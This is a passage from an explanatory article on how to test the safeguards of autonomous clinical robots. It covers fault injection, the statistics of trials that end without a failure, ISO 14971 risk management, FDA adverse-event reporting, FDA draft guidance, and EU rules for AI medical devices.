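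Control eventually has to return to the robot. If the robot asks for help when its estimated risk rises above 20% and resumes when the risk falls below 20%, small fluctuations around that value will cause repeated handovers. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot resumes only when its risk has fallen below a second threshold and its proposed movement agrees with the supervisor's. In surgery, the surgeon should also have to confirm the return, because a surgeon who wrongly believes the robot has taken over may let go of the controls.

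## Testing whether the safeguards work

A robot can complete every trial without using its safeguards. Twenty successful biopsies on motionless patients reveal little about what the robot would do if the next patient moved. Testers therefore have to cause the failures the safeguards should handle and measure what happens.

### Beyond task success

Suppose a team tests a needle robot in 200 runs on a model liver. In 100 runs, a motor shifts the liver by 10 mm at a random moment. The robot should then stop before the needle advances another 5 mm, and call a doctor to finish. In the other 100 runs, nothing moves. (The figures are illustrative.)

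| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| The liver shifted and the robot gave a warning | 92 of 100 |
| It also stopped within 5 mm | 87 of 100 |
| The doctor then finished safely | 83 of 100 |
| Nothing moved, but the robot gave a warning | 5 of 100 |

The detector missed 8 failures, a detection rate of 92%, but only 83 of the 100 shifts ended well for the imaginary patient. The other bad outcomes came from slow stops and unsuccessful handovers, which a test of the detector alone would not include.

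Testers should measure the response time from the first sign of trouble in the sensor readings until the robot reaches its safe state, because the needle may still be moving when the alarm sounds. At 5 mm per second, the needle can advance 3.5 mm during a 0.7-second response and 9.5 mm during a 1.9-second one. An average of 0.8 seconds would look acceptable even if a few runs took 1.9 seconds, so testers should also report the slowest runs.

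Contact tests should also record more than a pass or a fail. A force of 5.1 N for a tenth of a second and a force of 30 N for two seconds both exceed a 5 N limit, but the 30 N force is far more likely to injure someone. Testers can record the peak force, how long it lasted, the area of contact and the part of the body touched.

False alarms are hard to count when a robot is treating a patient. To find out whether a warning was needless, someone has to let the robot continue, as Empleo and colleagues did with their simulated suturing robot. A surgeon who takes over from a robot during an operation never learns whether it would have failed. Hospital records can show how many handovers took place, but researchers can only estimate how many were unnecessary.

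When a safeguard depends on a person, that person's part needs testing too. Cho and colleagues write that researchers have given much less thought to how surgeons check a robot than to what the robot can do. Studies of newer registration methods, for instance, mostly measure how well the images align rather than whether an operator could recognise a bad alignment. If a manufacturer relies on surgeons to notice a 3 mm error, it should show them a mixture of correct and faulty registrations and count how many faulty ones they accept.

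### From simulation to patients

Developers usually start where failures are cheap and move towards patients as the evidence improves.

| Stage | What it is good for | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of runs, including dangerous faults | Errors in the physics or sensors that the simulator leaves out |
| Phantom (a model of the body) | Real sensors and motors, with a target whose position is known | Bleeding, reflexes and most variation in anatomy |
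| Tissue outside the body | Real texture, and differences between specimens | Blood flow, breathing and a patient's reactions |
| Live animals | Breathing, bleeding and some complications | Human anatomy, and the behaviour of a conscious patient |
| Shadow deployment | Real patients and staff, at little physical risk | How tissue and people respond to the robot's own movements |
| Supervised clinical use | The whole system, including its staff | Very rare failures, or what would have happened without the supervisor |

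In shadow deployment, the software runs during ordinary care and calculates what it would do, but a clinician does the work. Developers can then compare its warnings with what happened. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists shadow deployment among the types of evidence the FDA is considering for devices built on generative AI, which range from tests on past patient data to prospective studies. In robots, the method is better suited to testing sensing than movement. A vein detector can be tested this way because the vein is in the same place whoever holds the needle, but a program that pulls tissue into shape cannot be fully tested because, after the surgeon's first pull, the tissue is no longer where the program would have left it.

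Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose. Testers can freeze a camera image, add 2 mm to every depth reading, delay commands by 200 milliseconds or unplug a force sensor. They should repeat each fault in different phases of the procedure, since a frozen image matters more when the needle is in the liver than when it is above the skin. Testing twelve faults in five phases, with 50 runs of each combination, takes 3,000 runs. A simulator can finish those in days, but that is too many to attempt on animals.

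Testing with faults of different sizes can expose a gap between two safeguards. Suppose a robot keeps 1.86 mm away from a vessel, but its software reliably detects a depth bias only above 3 mm. A bias of 2.5 mm could then use up the whole margin without triggering an alarm. The team can widen the margin, or make the detector more sensitive and accept more false alarms.

Testers can inject only the faults they have thought of. They also tend to choose clear-cut ones, such as a completely black image, although a slightly dirty lens is more likely in a hospital. The team should therefore use a later stage partly to find new faults, which it can add to the simulator before testing the next version.

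### How many trials without a failure

If a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that remains compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate could be as high as |
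|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for more than about 30 trials. SRT-H succeeded on all eight gallbladders, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

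Even a robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of passing that test, which requires 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 28,000. A team can allow for one failure by planning about 4,700 trials instead. It has to decide this in advance, because it can't claim 95% confidence if it keeps adding trials until the result looks good.

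The same arithmetic applies to a detector, except that n is the number of failures it had to detect. In Thompson and colleagues' 40 trials, the detector missed 2 of the robot's 21 failures, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 27%.

Fault injection lets testers cause faults deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose patients shift in 1 procedure in 100, and a detector catches all of 60 shifts that testers cause. Its miss rate is then below 4.9% at 95% confidence, so an undetected shift should occur in fewer than about 1 in 2,000 procedures. Without staged shifts, testers would need about 6,000 procedures with no undetected shift to reach the same conclusion. The estimate from staged shifts holds only if patients really shift in 1 procedure in 100 and the staged shifts are as hard to detect as real ones.

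### Repeated trials on similar tissue

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but trials on the same piece of tissue are not. Suppose a robot fails whenever the artery takes an unusual course, which happens in 1 patient in 20. It will fail every time on such a specimen and may succeed every time on the others. A set of eight specimens has a 66% chance of containing no unusual artery. Running 400 trials on each specimen does not change that chance, even though the team could then report 3,200 successes.

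Statisticians often correct for this with an effective number of trials,

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials on each specimen and ρ measures how alike the results from one specimen are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different specimens) to 1 (always the same). Take 3,000 trials on 30 livers, with 100 on each.

| ρ | Effective trials | Failure rate could be as high as |
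|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The correction is approximate for rare failures, and a team that saw no failures cannot estimate ρ from its own results. The cautious choice is to use the number of livers as the sample size. The same problem arises when all the trials share one supervising surgeon, one ultrasound scanner, one hospital or one batch of plastic phantoms. With a fixed budget, 300 trials on 300 specimens usually give better evidence about new patients than 3,000 trials on 30, although repeated trials on the same specimen help measure noise.

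Software updates weaken the evidence further. If developers retrain a network after 2,000 successful trials, the new version may fail in cases the old one handled. They can replay recordings from the earlier trials and repeat the injected faults, but they cannot simply add the next 1,000 successes to the first 2,000.

### From a hazard to a tested safeguard

No team can test everything 3,000 times, so teams have to decide which failures to test most. To do this, medical device manufacturers use the international standard ISO 14971, which defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The liver needle robot built by Zhang and colleagues, which cannot tell when the patient moves, serves as an example here, with invented numbers.

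1. The team describes how harm could arise. The hazard is a sharp needle. The patient slides sideways after registration and nobody notices, so the needle guide points at a vessel. The harm is serious bleeding.
2. It estimates the probability. If an unnoticed shift occurs in 2% of procedures and leads to serious bleeding in 5% of those cases, the probability is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000.
3. It compares this with a limit that the manufacturer has already set, say 1 in 10,000 for serious bleeding. The risk is ten times too high.
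4. It looks for ways to reduce the risk, in a fixed order of preference. The best is a safer design, such as mounting the robot on the patient so that the two move together. The next is a protective measure, such as a camera that watches a marker on the skin and blocks the needle if the marker moves. Warnings and training come last.
5. It verifies that the product contains the measure and that the measure works. To bring the risk down to 1 in 10,000, the camera has to catch at least 90% of the shifts. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 29 staged shifts without a miss.
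6. It checks whether the measure creates new risks. The marker could peel off, or a false alarm could leave the needle in the liver for longer.
7. After the robot goes on sale, the team compares its estimates with experience. If patients turn out to shift twice as often as it assumed, the risk with the camera is 1 in 5,000, and the team has to improve the safeguard.

The method gives each safeguard a stated purpose and a test it can fail. Its weak point is the estimates in the second step. A manufacturer may have good records of how often a motor fails, but few records of how often a network mistakes an artery for a vein, and none for a situation nobody has thought of. ISO 14971 also leaves the acceptable level of risk to the manufacturer's policy, within legal limits. Two companies could therefore follow it properly and test the same safeguard to different standards.

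The order of preference in step 4 matters for robots that rely on supervision. An instruction to watch the live image is easy to add, but Cho and colleagues' experiments on registration suggest that people can miss errors even when looking for them. A manufacturer that counts the doctor's attention as a safeguard should have to show how often it works.

### What hospitals report

Accident reports provide more evidence once a robot is in use. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) examined 10,624 reports that the FDA received about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In 14.7% of the reports, burnt or broken instrument pieces fell into the patient. In 8.6%, instruments moved or operated in ways the surgeon did not intend, and in 7.3%, the team switched to a method without the robot.

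These figures are old and concern robots that surgeons controlled directly. A broken cable that makes an instrument move unexpectedly is a different problem from a robot that mislocates a vessel. The conversions are more relevant because they show that teams sometimes have to finish an operation without the robot, but they don't show how well a planned handover would work.

The percentages are also shares of reports, so they do not give a patient's risk. Calculating that risk requires the number of events and the number of procedures, and both are uncertain. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, but reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients. A surgeon who pulls the robot back just in time may report nothing.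 If staff report one event in ten, 50 reports represent 500 events. If press coverage then doubles the reporting rate, the robot will look twice as dangerous even though the number of events has not changed.

The public often depends on the manufacturer for the number of procedures performed. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* cites Intuitive's figure of over 3.1 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025, 18% more than the year before. An 18% rise in reports over the same period would therefore not suggest that the robots had become less safe. But a worldwide total can't be compared directly with a database of mainly American reports, and it does not show how often surgeons used a particular automatic function. To judge a robot that can request help, an analyst would also need to know how many times it did so.

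A registry can supply these numbers because it records every procedure, including the uneventful ones. In 2021, the FDA urged academic and research institutions, professional societies, robotic device experts and manufacturers to set up registries for all uses of surgical robots, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA warns over use of robotically assisted surgical devices*.

Accident reports seldom identify uncertainty as the cause. Suppose a needle stops 5 mm from its target and punctures a vessel. The person filing the report sees the bleeding and the needle's position, and might categorize the event as unintended movement. The report would be the same whether the cause was a registration bias, an unusually deep breath, or a network that gave the wrong vessel 99% confidence. The FDA updated its adverse event codes and the instructions for choosing them on 21 August 2026, according to its log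 of medical device announcements, *CDRH New* (2026). Better codes make reports easier to sort, but they can't supply information that nobody recorded.

A clinical robot could log its sensor readings, its estimates and their stated uncertainty, the alarm threshold, the commands it sent and the time of each handover, all timestamped by the same clock. An investigator could then see whether the robot reported low uncertainty when its estimate was wrong, which calls for a better uncertainty estimate, or reported high uncertainty but stopped too late, which calls for a faster response.

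### The FDA's draft guidance and workshop

On 24 September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before they can sell robotically assisted surgical devices. These devices let a surgeon use software to control and move instruments through small incisions, according to the agency's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* page. According to Kelly, the draft's subjects include system stability, the surgeon's view, wireless technology, clinical data, labelling and training, as well as the criteria for delay and position control.

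The draft excludes the robots that most need the tests described above. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), published by Medmarc, an insurer of medical device companies, explains that the draft applies to systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. The draft leaves out autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates remotely, from a console outside the operating room, though the FDA says some of its recommendations may still be relevant to them. Tests of delay are a clear candidate, because a late command is dangerous whether it comes from a surgeon or a program. A maker of autonomous robots would have to look elsewhere for an accepted way to test for missed failures or to test handovers.

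The draft guidance may also change. *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements and address questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations. Animal testing and simulations affect how much a manufacturer can prove about a robot before it reaches patients.

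The FDA scheduled a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots for 2 and 3 December 2026. The workshop covers all robotic medical devices that interact with patients, not only surgical ones, and the FDA invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to describe their experience. According to Medmarc, the programme also includes terminology, technical questions, benefits and risks, and considerations for future policy. The FDA last updated its announcement on 25 November, before the workshop, so the page lists aims but no conclusions. Because the FDA is still discussing terminology, it is probably some way from setting test requirements.

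A separate FDA paper from August 2026 may indicate how the agency is thinking, although it covers medical devices built on generative AI, not robots in particular, and does not commit the FDA to any approach. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the paper rates risk on two scales, how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also compares evaluating a device to training and credentialing a clinician, with tests of knowledge and safety behaviour first and evidence from realistic conditions afterwards. Mondaq also reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. For clinical robots, this would be hard to defend while accident reports are incomplete and procedures go uncounted. It would be more reasonable if manufacturers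 had to keep detailed logs and a registry from the first patient.

### European rules

In the European Union, a clinical robot that counts as a medical device falls under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence before the device can go on sale. The manufacturer has to manage risks, evaluate the device clinically and keep collecting data once it is on sale.

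The EU's AI Act adds duties for devices that use AI. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device. An AI system that guides a needle would normally be high-risk. In 2026 these duties did not yet apply to medical devices.

Several of the EU AI Act's requirements closely match the safeguards a clinical robot needs. The system must log events automatically and cope with errors and faults, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. The people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and bring it to a halt in a safe state. For a robot with a needle in a moving liver, the manufacturer would have to work out what that safe state is. The Act sets no numerical limits for missed failures or response times,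 so the manufacturer must also propose them and convince the notified body that its tests support them.
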